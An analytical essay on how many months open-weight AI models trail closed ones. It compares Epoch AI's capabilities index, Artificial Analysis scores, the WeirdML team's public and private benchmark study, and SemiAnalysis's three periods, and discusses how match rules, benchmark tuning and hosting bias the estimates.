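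He valued the secrets at 10 to 100 times as much computing power, or possibly more. His own growth estimates allow a rough conversion into months. Effective compute is the computing power that goes into training a model, multiplied by how efficiently the developer's methods use it. Aschenbrenner's best guess was that it would grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, which is 5 factors of ten, or 1.25 a year. Suppose that a closed company has *A* times the effective compute of an open-weight developer, and that both grow at this rate. The open-weight developer then reaches the closed company's present level after

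log₁₀(*A*) ÷ 1.25 years.

A tenfold advantage in effective compute gives a lead of about 10 months, and a hundredfold advantage about 19. Separate advantages multiply, so a company with methods ten times as efficient and ten times as many chips would also be about 19 months ahead. The calculation assumes that ability depends only on effective compute, so it leaves out the large gains Aschenbrenner also expected from what he called "unhobbling", such as teaching a model to reason step by step or use tools.

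The same formula applies to the other common argument for a growing lag, that training keeps getting more expensive. Higher costs lengthen the lag only if closed companies' spending rises faster than open-weight developers' spending. If both spend ten times as much, *A* stays the same and so does the lag.

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi pointed out in July 2026 that training a model involves hardware and energy costs on a scale that ordinary open-source projects never had to bear. Artzi suspects that some of the money for open models comes from Chinese industrial policy, but concedes that outsiders probably can't tell how far Chinese developers depend on the state. If they do depend on it, a change of policy in Beijing could lengthen the lag even if the technology stayed the same.

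Aschenbrenner's forecast that American companies would be far ahead depended on their secrets not leaking, and he expected the secrets to leak if the companies did not change course. He predicted that the companies would develop the key breakthroughs over the following 12 to 24 months and "promptly leak them to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. He argued that thousands of people knew the important secrets, that the companies barely checked their backgrounds, and that a rival could hire one of them.

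Aschenbrenner was writing about China's government and leading companies, not open-weight models. But Chinese companies have since published many of the best open-weight models, so a leak to China would tend to shorten the lag. His essays therefore imply a long lag if security improves and a much shorter one if it doesn't. He expected security to stay bad unless American AI companies changed course.

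### Why the lag might shrink

The Google researcher had made much the same point about secrets a year earlier, arguing that competitors could be assumed to know whatever Google knew because its researchers regularly left for other companies. But the researcher thought secrecy was hopeless and wanted Google to publish more, while Aschenbrenner wanted companies to guard their secrets better.

Open-weight developers can also learn from a closed model without knowing how it was made, by training their own model on its answers (distillation). The $300 Vicuna, an early example, was trained on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online, which got around OpenAI's restrictions on its API. A company can limit how many answers one customer collects, but it can't sell a model without letting customers see its output.

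Distillation requires an existing closed model to copy, so it can bring an open model close behind the frontier but is by itself a poor way to get ahead. Artzi adds that if the claims about distillation are true, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". If free copies took enough revenue from closed companies, those companies might spend less on new models. There would then be less to copy, and the lag could be short because the frontier had slowed down.

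More efficient training shortens the lag only when open-weight developers gain more from it than closed companies do, for example because the closed companies had already found the method and kept it secret. According to TIME, more efficient algorithms sometimes let open models perform as well as closed ones with less computing power. This makes powerful open models more likely, but closed companies can use published research too. If a published method doubles everyone's effective compute, neither *A* nor the lag changes.

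The measured lag can also shrink if closed companies wait longer before releasing their models. The lag is usually counted from release, so a company that finishes a model in January and tests its safety until June gives everyone else five more months to catch up before the count begins. Cloutier and colleagues considered whether this explained the quick catch-up of 2026 and doubted it. They estimated that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Claude Fable 5, assuming training ended in mid-February. OpenAI had held back GPT-4 for almost twice as long.

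In their explanation, a closed company discovers something important, such as how to train a model to reason at length, and jumps ahead. Other developers then work out what it did, partly by distillation, and close the gap until the next discovery. They write that "nothing stays secret forever", and by their count open models have needed about half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before.

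If this is right, the lag at any moment depends a good deal on how recently somebody made a discovery. Aschenbrenner published his essays three months before OpenAI released o1-preview, which began such a jump. Forecasters who answered Carlini's survey that November had seen o1-preview but not R1, which DeepSeek released eight weeks later.

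## The lag on indices that combine many benchmarks

Carlini defined a match by average score over a diverse range of benchmarks. Averages are comparable only if both models took the same tests, and usually they didn't. Developers stop reporting a benchmark once every new model gets nearly full marks on it, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no test in common. Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, allows comparisons between models that took different tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores old and new models on one fixed set of tests. The two indices give very different lags for some of the same models.

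### How the ECI turns many scores into one

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the statistics behind the ECI. Three of the five researchers work at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work and sells closed models. The team collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than one in five of the possible combinations.

They assume that three numbers determine each score: the ability of the model, *C*, the difficulty of the benchmark, *D*, and the benchmark's slope, *α*. The predicted score is

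score = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)).

σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small increase in ability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them.

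Suppose two models have never taken the same benchmark. The first scores 73% on a benchmark with difficulty 1 and slope 2. Since σ(1) is about 0.73 and the slope is 2, its ability is half a unit above the difficulty, at 1.5. The second scores 27% on a benchmark with difficulty 2.5 and the same slope, so its ability is half a unit below the difficulty, at 2.0. The second model is more capable, despite its much lower score.

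The shape of the curve is also why a single benchmark is useful for only a year or two. With a slope of 2, half a unit of extra ability raises a model's score from 50% to 73%. Near the top, the same improvement raises it from 98.2% to 99.3%, a gain that is hard to distinguish from noise. Near the bottom, two models of quite different ability can both score close to zero.

Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimate them together with the abilities and slopes. A computer searches for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. Many solutions fit equally well, because adding 1 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The researchers therefore fix one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope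 1.

For the published index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on the paper's scale is about 24 ECI points.

Ho and colleagues say that one number can't describe a model, yet their method's weakest assumption is that it can. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse pattern. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained 81% of the variation on average, which is good for such a simple formula. An open-weight model that specialises in coding could match the best closed models at coding and still be many months behind on the ECI.

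### Epoch AI's figure for early 2026

Epoch AI found an average lag of four months over the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It calculated each day's lag as the time since closed models pulled significantly ahead of that day's best open-weight model.

A closed model counts as matched if the open-weight model beats it in at least 5% of Epoch's re-estimates of the index. Epoch makes each re-estimate by bootstrapping, which means it draws a new set of benchmark scores at random from the real ones, with some repeated and others left out, and refits the index.

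Epoch AI compares the two models within each new fit. This matters because most of the uncertainty in their scores is about where the whole top end of the scale lies, which moves both models up or down together. In Epoch's May table, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has an interval from 148.44 to 159.28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro has one from 155.08 to 165.39. The intervals overlap by about four points, so comparing them alone could make the models look tied. Epoch's September 2026 table lists no interval for GPT-5, so it apparently holds that model at exactly 150 in every fit. In that table, Kimi K2.6's interval is only about 3 points wide, compared with nearly 11 in May.

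Kimi K2.6 was released on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.60 in the May table. The earliest closed model with a higher score is Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.45. Counting from that model's release, Kimi K2.6 was 153 days, or about five months, behind when it came out. The best closed model that day was GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.73, about six points higher.

The looser rule shortens the lag in jumps, so a couple of index points can determine whether it is five months or half that. If Kimi K2.6 beats Gemini 3 Pro in 5% of the new fits, the lag runs from 11 December, when GPT-5.2 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro as the best closed model, and falls to 4.3 months. GPT-5.2 Pro scores only 0.74 points more than Gemini 3 Pro. If Kimi K2.6 also passes the 5% test against GPT-5.2 Pro, the lag runs from the next record on 5 February and falls to 2.4 months.

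Over the whole period, the strict rule adds two months to Epoch AI's average, which is half the headline figure. Either rule is defensible. The loose one avoids treating a difference of a fraction of a point as real, but it always favors the open-weight model in such close cases.

Under a strict rule, though, tiny changes in a score can move the lag by months. In Epoch's May table, GLM-5.1, the successor to the Chinese company Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5, scores 149.94. That is 0.06 points below GPT-5, so GLM-5.1 was eight months behind when it was released in April. In the September table, after Epoch had added more data and refitted the index, GLM-5.1 scores 150.85, above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and its lag is 4.6 months.

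The daily lag swings widely, though averaging over days smooths out some of the variation. By the strict rule, Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months behind when Moonshot released it in late January. The lag grew to 8.4 months by 19 April because no open-weight model had yet passed GPT-5, then fell to five months the next day, when Kimi K2.6 did.

### Why 8 points is not the same as four months

Epoch AI put the average score gap for the same period at 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. An 8-point gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The score gap doesn't depend on a match rule.

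The research organisation METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. According to Epoch AI, when the ECI was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of that length. If that still holds, an 8-point gap means the best closed models in early 2026 could handle tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models.

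The 8 points and the four months in Epoch's summary are not equivalent measures of the gap. Epoch AI calculated that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, based on the 13 models that set records in that time. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, and four months is less than 5 points. Most of the difference comes from the 5% rule, which leaves out the last few points between an open-weight model and a closed one. The strict average of six months fits the score gap much better.

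### The earlier figure of three months

The three-month lag that Epoch AI reported in October 2025 was an average since January 2023. The underlying estimate was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The interval for the 7-point score gap ran from 0 to 14. Epoch described the new figure of four months as slightly larger, but it is well inside the October interval, so the two results are not evidence that the lag grew.

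The figures also come from different calculations. For the October figure, Epoch averaged over score levels instead of days. It drew lines tracking the record scores of closed and open-weight models, then measured the horizontal distance between the lines at every score both had reached.

DeepSeek's R1 illustrates the difference. In the September 2026 table, R1 scores 139.72, and the best open-weight model before it, DeepSeek V3, scores 133.12. Closed models reached the part of this range up to 136.64 on 12 September 2024, with OpenAI's o1-mini, and the rest on 17 December, with o1. When R1 came out on 20 January 2025, the lag was therefore 130 days for scores up to 136.64 and 34 days for scores above that. Averaged over the whole range, the lag is about 85 days, or 2.8 months. A daily count uses only R1's own score, so it starts at 34 days.

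Epoch's October method also counted two models as matched when the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. By this rule, DeepSeek-V2, at 125, caught up with GPT-4, at 126, about 14 months after GPT-4's release. Without this allowance, GPT-4 kept its lead until Llama 3.1 405B appeared in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release. Llama 3.1 405B also settled Metaculus' question on the same subject. The result depends on the version of GPT-4, as traders on Manifold suspected it would. The June 2023 version scores about four points lower than the original in Epoch's September table, and Llama 3 70B had already passed that version in April 2024.

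An allowance for error shortens the measured lag by more months when progress is slow. From GPT-4 to early 2025, the best score among models that don't reason at length rose by only 6 points a year. Ignoring a 2-point deficit shortens the lag by four months at that rate, but by less than two months at 14 points a year. Because the October period included the slow years, the lenient rule probably contributed more to its short average than to the average for 2026.

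The lag has also varied widely around this average. Epoch rated Llama 3.1 405B on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. There was no measurable lag during the seven weeks between the releases of Llama 3.1 405B and o1-mini.

Some of the October scores were also imprecise. At the time, Epoch scored each setting of a model separately, and GPT-5 got 150.00 with medium reasoning time and 148.45 with more. The extra reasoning is unlikely to have made GPT-5 worse, so differences of a point or two were probably noise. By May, Epoch was giving each model a single score.

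### The same models on Artificial Analysis's index

yaroslavvb calculated the lag from scores that Artificial Analysis had on its website on 17 June 2026. The calculation covers 324 open-weight models and keeps the 23 that beat every open-weight model before them. The widest lag is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. The smallest is 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and the latest is 3.4 months, for GLM-5.2 in June.

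This method counts each lag once, at release, and makes no allowance for error. To compare the two indices fairly, we can apply the strict rule to the scores in Epoch AI's September table and count each lag on the day of release:

| Open-weight model | Lag on Artificial Analysis's index | Level with | Strict lag on the ECI | First closed model above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 9.8 months | Claude 3 Opus | 3.4 months | o1-preview and o1-mini |
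| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.5 months | GPT-5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | GPT-5.4 | 6.9 months | Gemini 3 Pro |

On one index, open-weight developers went from ten months behind to two or three, but on the other the same three models show the lag getting longer. The model with the widest lag on one index has the smallest on the other. Both columns use the same counting rule, so the difference comes from how the indices rank the models. On the ECI, DeepSeek V3 is nearly 7 points above Claude 3 Opus, and GLM-5.2 is more than 4 points below GPT-5.4.

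For DeepSeek V3, the ECI is probably more accurate. yaroslavvb applied version 4.1 of Artificial Analysis's index, whose tests are hard for 2026 models, to every model back to 2023. Early models get very few of these questions right, which puts them on the flat bottom of the logistic curve, where a few lucky answers can change their order. yaroslavvb warns that the order of the 2023 models is noisy for this reason, and removed one small model, Solar Mini, by hand because the index ranked it above clearly stronger ones such as Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B. Claude 3 Opus dates from early 2024, so the same problem may well affect the 9.8-month figure. The ECI includes easier tests from that period, which can distinguish DeepSeek V3 from Claude 3 Opus.

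Choosing between the indices is harder for 2026. Artificial Analysis's recent scores are well above the floor, and its fixed set of tests is an advantage, since Epoch has to infer a model's ability from whichever benchmarks somebody happened to run. But a single weighted average doesn't show whether a model did well on all the tests or only a few. DeepSeek V4 Pro also matters less on the ECI than the table suggests. Kimi K2.6 had come out four days earlier with a higher score, so V4 Pro was never the best open-weight model on that index, and its 8.5-month lag would not enter Epoch's average.

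### What the ECI leaves out

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer than its estimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and closed companies don't always release their best models. It adds that open-weight developers seem to tune their models to well-known benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers do. The ECI can't correct for this because its formula counts higher scores as higher ability, even when a developer has trained specifically for the tests in the index.

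Another weakness is that developers report some of the scores themselves and can publish only the flattering ones. Epoch reduces this effect by including results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not they are flattering.

Missing results can also make the lag look too long. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to enter the index, and outsiders often test the leading closed models first. In October 2025 Epoch AI warned that the then-current gap probably looked larger than it was, because it did not yet have enough results for newer open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b. The best open-weight model in its data was the May 2025 version of R1, which trailed GPT-5 by about 10 points. Epoch AI expected the newer models to beat R1.

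The warning turned out to be right, though gpt-oss-120b was a bad example, because it scored more than a point below R1 once Epoch had enough results to rate it. The data had also been missing Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in July 2025. On the May 2026 scores, that model was only about 4 points behind GPT-5, so the gap in Epoch's October data for that time was more than twice as large as it should have been.

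Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in, so the score gap between two models can change after both have been scored. Between May and September 2026, Kimi K2.6 fell from 151.60 to 151.00 and GPT-5.4 Pro rose from 157.73 to 158.55. The gap between them grew from 6.1 to 7.6 points, although neither model had changed. Kimi K2.6's lag on the strict rule stayed at five months because Gemini 3 Pro was still the first closed model above it. Refitting can change the lag, however, when a closed record's score is close to the open model's, as with GLM-5.1.

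### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, after both calculations. It scores 157.33 in Epoch AI's September table, more than 5 points above GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. The day before the release, open-weight models were 7.9 months behind by the strict rule and 10.5 points below Claude Fable 5, the best closed model. Kimi K3 cut the lag to 4.4 months, counted from the release of GPT-5.4 Pro, and the score gap to about 5 points.

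Epoch has not published a lag for Kimi K3 under its 5% rule, but Kimi K3 is 1.2 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, so it would almost certainly count as a match. GPT-5.4 Pro held the closed record until 23 April, which would make the lag about 2.8 months. By 1 September no open-weight model in the table had beaten Kimi K3, and its strict lag had grown to 5.9 months. Closed models had not set a new record since June either, so the score gap was the same as in July.

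Kimi K3 did even better on Artificial Analysis's index, scoring 57, behind only Claude Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. Claude Fable 5 had come out 37 days earlier. Unless an older closed model also had exactly 57, Kimi K3's lag by yaroslavvb's method was 1.2 months, the smallest so far. So the two indices still disagreed in the summer, with one giving more than three times the lag of the other.

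GPT-6 Astra came out just after Epoch collected the data for its September table. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives it a score of 57, the same as Kimi K3's in July. The company has made its index harder since July, so the equal scores do not mean that an open-weight model had matched Astra before its release. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 59 in July. According to Artificial Analysis, version 5.0.1 of the index combines nine tests and no longer includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that was part of the June version. Anyone extending yaroslavvb's chart will have to take all the scores again from one version, which may also change the old lags.

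No score for GLM-5.3 on the general ECI has turned up, though Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that puts it six to seven months behind on a separate hacking index. No index result has turned up that shows an open-weight model level with Astra either, so open-weight developers' lag behind it is still growing. OpenAI already has a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked second on its index in November.

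## The lag on single benchmarks, public and private

Epoch AI made the first systematic measurement of the lag in November 2024, before it had an index, by comparing open-weight and closed models one benchmark at a time. It examined hundreds of notable models from 2018 onwards, comparing the best ones on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and the computing power used to train them. The best open models were about a year behind, as TIME reported, and Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first GPT-4.

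The one-year figure covers a wide range. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, reports that Epoch's lag ran from 5 to 22 months depending on the task. Carlini's estimate of two years, from the same month, was just above the top of that range, and an estimate of six months would have been near the bottom.

The 16-month lag also depends on the test. It fits MMLU, on which Llama 3.1 405B narrowly beat GPT-4. But when Epoch AI ran the science test GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 scored 33% and Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024, scored 38%. By that test, an open-weight model had matched GPT-4 after 13 months. However, Epoch used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and each score has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of more than 3 points, so the 5-point lead could be luck.

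The lag on GPQA Diamond changed quickly. GPT-4 Turbo passed 40% in November 2023, and the open-weight DeepSeek-V2 followed six months later. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 50% in June 2024, and Llama 3.1 405B reached 51% after 33 days. By the end of the year, OpenAI's o1 was 20 points ahead of the best open-weight model, Microsoft's Phi-4, but Phi-4 was only about three months behind closed models. It scored 57.5% in December, according to Epoch AI's later figures, and the first closed model to score higher was o1-mini in September.

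The opposite happened on clembench, a benchmark in which models play conversational games. *clembench-2024* (2024) reports that the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 55 points in June 2023 and by 25 points in May 2024. The latest open-weight gain came from Llama 3 70B, partly because it was better at giving answers in the required format. The best closed score hardly changed over those eleven months, but no open-weight model reached it, so the lag grew by eleven months while the score gap more than halved.

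### Seventeen benchmarks

*How far behind are open models?* is a 2026 study by the team that runs WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. It covers about 110 lags on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. Almost all the scores come from a database that Epoch AI maintains.

The team measures a backward-looking lag at each mark, as in the example of o1-preview and R1. The lag is the time between the first closed model passing the mark and the first open-weight model passing it. If the same two models come first at several marks on one benchmark, the team counts the pair only once, so one big jump can't dominate the result.

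The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Both lags were shortest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and have grown since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the leading closed models less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks, which is consistent with both figures. Counting only Chinese open-weight models changes the lag little from July 2024 onwards but makes it notably longer before then, presumably because Meta was ahead of the Chinese developers.

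The team takes the similar trend on two separate sets of benchmarks as a sign, though not proof, that the trend is real. The similarity makes it unlikely that one or two odd benchmarks produced the result. But both curves are based on the same models, so they are not independent confirmations.

The method also tends to give a longer lag than counting from the new model's own level. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 20% on some benchmark. One closed model passes 25% in January, another passes 30% in April, and a third passes 35% in August. In December a new open-weight model scores 36%. The WeirdML team would record lags of 11, 8 and 4 months, an average of 7.7. yaroslavvb would record only the 4-month lag.

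One reader of the study encountered this with Kimi K2.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The study lists a lag of about ten months for K2.5, but Grok 4, the oldest closed model the reader named as beating it, was less than seven months older. The team replied that K2.5 was less than ten months behind, but that it had also closed an older gap that no open-weight model had closed before, and they had to count that gap somewhere.

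So the lag of 8 to 10 months isn't directly comparable to the four-month average from Epoch AI's index. But the team used the same method for public and private benchmarks, so the method alone is unlikely to explain the difference between their lags.

### Do developers tune open models to public tests?

The WeirdML team thinks the difference comes from developers of open-weight models, who may fail to remove benchmark questions from their training data or may train for the test on purpose. Cloutier and colleagues describe how a developer can train for the test without using the real questions, by building many practice tasks that closely mimic the benchmark and training the model on those by trial and error. RedMonk (2026) recalls that companies were already gaming benchmarks almost to the point of irrelevance decades ago, in the "TPC-C wars", named after a test of database systems.

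The best closed score on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2.5 points a month between June 2023 and December 2024. At that pace, tuning would have to raise open-weight models' public scores by about 10 points more than it raises closed models' scores to take four months off the lag. LMSYS Org used reworded questions to raise a small model's scores by more than 10 points, but its researchers were cheating deliberately to make a point. An average of 10 points across nine benchmarks and many developers seems a lot for tuning alone.

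Closed companies tune their models for benchmarks too. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert gives Google's Gemini 3 as an example of a model with "incredible benchmarks" that hardly anyone uses for agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own). The team's explanation therefore works only if open-weight developers do more of this tuning. The team says they might, because the big closed companies probably have more varied data, more business customers and more feedback from real use, and so have less need to care about benchmark scores. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, but it also warned that small open models are more likely to be optimised for specific benchmarks.

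A less suspicious explanation is that different people ran the tests. The WeirdML team checked where every benchmark's scores came from:

| Where the scores come from | Public benchmarks | Private benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One independent evaluator, comparable settings | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR's time horizons |
| Mostly independent, with a caveat | Aider Polyglot, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, FictionLiveBench |
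| Largely from developers or other submitters | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench | none |

All four benchmarks in the bottom row are public. Developers usually can't run a private benchmark themselves, so they can't pick their best attempt or the most favourable settings. Humanity's Last Exam is weaker evidence than its place in the table suggests, because the data had almost no Chinese open-weight models. The team added five by hand from public or self-reported sources, and every first crossing by an open-weight model on that test comes from those five.

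Self-reporting could therefore make the public lag too short even if no developer had trained on test questions. It may not have, because closed companies also supplied many of the MMLU and GSM8K scores, and flattering scores on both sides would partly cancel out. Comparing only the six benchmarks in the top row would test the tuning explanation much better, but the study doesn't report that comparison.

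### Biases in the private figure

The private benchmarks have problems of their own, and most of them make the lag look longer.

The first is hosting. People who run private benchmarks don't want to send their questions to a Chinese developer, which might keep them. The WeirdML team, METR and Epoch AI therefore run open-weight models through other companies that promise not to store any data. These companies' software sometimes has bugs that make a model slightly worse, which is hard to detect. If closed models gain 2.5 points a month on a benchmark, a hosting bug that lowers an open-weight model's score by 5 points adds two months to its lag. Nobody has measured the size of this effect in practice. It would be a serious alternative to the tuning explanation, because it mostly affects private tests.

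Some of the "private" tests are also less private for closed companies. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. If that helped OpenAI's models, they reached each score earlier than they otherwise would have, which makes the lag look too long. Outsiders can't download the ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 questions, but to test a closed model, the ARC Prize Foundation has to send them through the developer's servers. Open-weight models run on other companies' servers, so their developers don't see the questions. Any leak would again favor closed models. FrontierMath, which counts as two benchmarks, and the two ARC-AGI tests make up half of the eight private benchmarks.

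Luck also lengthens the lag, on both public and private tests, because benchmarks typically include more closed models than open-weight ones. The first model to pass a mark has often had a slightly lucky run, and the side with more tested models gets more chances at one. Suppose several models would each average 48% over many runs, and chance moves a single result by about 3 points. Each model then has about a 25% chance of scoring 50% or more. If an evaluator tests four closed models and one open-weight model of this kind, the chance that at least one closed model reaches 50% is 68%, compared with 25% for the open-weight model.

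Missing models can bias the measured lag in either direction. The lag is too long if an evaluator never tested the open-weight model that would have passed a given score first, and too short if the untested model is the closed one that would have done so. The team discarded any lag it thought a missing model would have changed much, which leaves gaps in the data, especially for new releases.

One of these gaps in the data was DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, had scored the model at 46%. But CAISI had also scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 63%, about 6 points below its official score, so the team didn't want to mix the two sets of results. A reader calculated that an official score between 40% and 52% would put V4 about five months behind closed models from November 2025, and eight or nine months behind Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro. The team agreed and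 said scores like this could change its results. The team had expected V4 to shorten the lag more than it had so far.

Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, decided which lags to accept and wrote nearly all the code. The team reviewed its decisions and overruled some, each time to accept a lag that Opus had rejected. It isn't clear whether this raised or lowered the averages. Some readers will dislike that Opus is itself a closed company's model, but its reasons for each decision are public, and anyone can redo the analysis with different decisions.

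Together, these problems make 8 to 10 months more likely to be too long than too short an estimate of the lag on these particular tests. But the team suspects that the lag on real work is longer than that, because developers train on the kinds of task that are easy to check automatically, which also end up in benchmarks, including private ones. The team calls this speculation, and its data can't confirm or rule it out.

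### WeirdML on its own

WeirdML avoids several of these problems. A single team, not led by a model developer, runs every model in the same way, and the questions are private. A model has to write a program that solves an unusual machine-learning task, which requires understanding an unfamiliar dataset. It gets five attempts per run, and only the best counts. The team usually does five runs on each of 19 tasks and averages the results.

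The team's earlier analysis, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, covered only WeirdML and apparently dates from the summer of 2025. Llama 3.1 405B had needed more than a year to match GPT-4, counting from June 2023 because the original GPT-4's context window was too small for the tasks. Then, in September 2024, o1-preview went far ahead of every earlier model. Neither DeepSeek's R1, the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, nor the improved R1 of May 2025 caught up with o1. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 only roughly matched DeepSeek. The gap o1-preview had opened was still there eleven months later, and the team tentatively concluded that the lag was not shrinking.

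Open-weight models came closer to o1 on GPQA Diamond, which is public. In July 2025 the Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0, a fairly small open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. Epoch AI lists it at 74%, one point below o1, which was then seven months old. No open-weight model of any size had come close to catching up with o1 on the private benchmark by then.

This is better evidence for a real difference between public and private tests than the two averages, because neither OpenAI's access to FrontierMath nor the exposure of ARC's puzzles can have affected it. It still doesn't prove tuning, because answering science questions and writing machine-learning code are different skills, and bad hosting could have lowered the open-weight models' scores on WeirdML. It is also only one benchmark, and the team warned that it was extrapolating from very little data.

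### SemiAnalysis's three periods

Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis divided the years from 2023 to 2026 into three periods because they think each benchmark is suited to a particular time. Lambert says in Interconnects that the focus of benchmarking shifts every 12 to 18 months. For each period, Cloutier and colleagues chose benchmarks and measured how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model.

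| Period | Benchmarks | Closed model | Open-weight model that passed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling, 2022–2024 | GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA, MMLU-Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning, 2024–2025 | a set including AIME and Humanity's Last Exam | o1 | R1 of May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic, since 2025 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, BrowseComp-Plus, τ³-banking, DeepSWE | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |

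The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tests in the last row cover software engineering, web research and office work.

The company ran most of the tests itself. It served each open-weight model with the software and settings in use when the model came out, so the WeirdML team's concern about hosting should matter much less here. For the latest period it also chose newer benchmarks, which models were less likely to have memorised. The measured lag, 4.8 months, is still within the WeirdML team's range for public tests and well below its range for private ones. This is weak evidence against the idea that memorised questions explain the short public lag, but training on tasks that imitate benchmark questions would raise scores on a new benchmark too.

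The halving of the time from period to period, which Cloutier and colleagues call "remarkably consistent", rests on only three numbers, and the first and last could easily have been different. Llama 3.1 405B was probably not the first open-weight model to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3 70B, released three months earlier, scored 38% to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 30% in Epoch AI's runs on GPQA Diamond. Counting that model instead would cut the first figure to under 14 months.

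The last figure depends on which closed model is taken as the start of the period. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because most experts consider it the start, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better on their own tests, and it took six months for GLM-5.2 to pass its score. With both changes, the lags are roughly 14, 8.5 and 6 months. The lag still shrank each time, but by about a third instead of a half.

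The company was also sometimes generous in judging whether composite scores matched. It says DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, but V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5, so V3 was still behind under a strict match rule.

By August 2026, Kimi K3 scored higher on SemiAnalysis's tests than Claude Fable 5, which was only five weeks older. But SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Fable for their daily work. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products, such as its coding tool Claude Code, but mostly to benchmarks being an imperfect proxy for real work. The staff's preference is an anecdote from one firm, but it is consistent with the WeirdML team's suspicion about real tasks.

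### Differences between subjects

The lag may differ between subjects such as mathematics and coding. The WeirdML team sorted its benchmarks into four subject categories and found a clearly longer lag for "reasoning" than for the rest. But all three reasoning benchmarks are private, so the longer lag may have nothing to do with reasoning. FictionLiveBench, which tests how well models follow very long stories, did not fit any of the categories.

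There are also too few data points. The roughly 110 lags, split among four categories, average fewer than 30 each. They are spread over three years, and many involve the same few models. One strong release like R1 can end the lag on several benchmarks in a category on the same day. The team therefore declined to say much about subjects.

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Jamie Dborin (2026), who founded the AI company Doubleword, used the same calculation to find the lag on 18 measures from Artificial Analysis. The average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months for the whole period. The coding lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other measures grew moderately.

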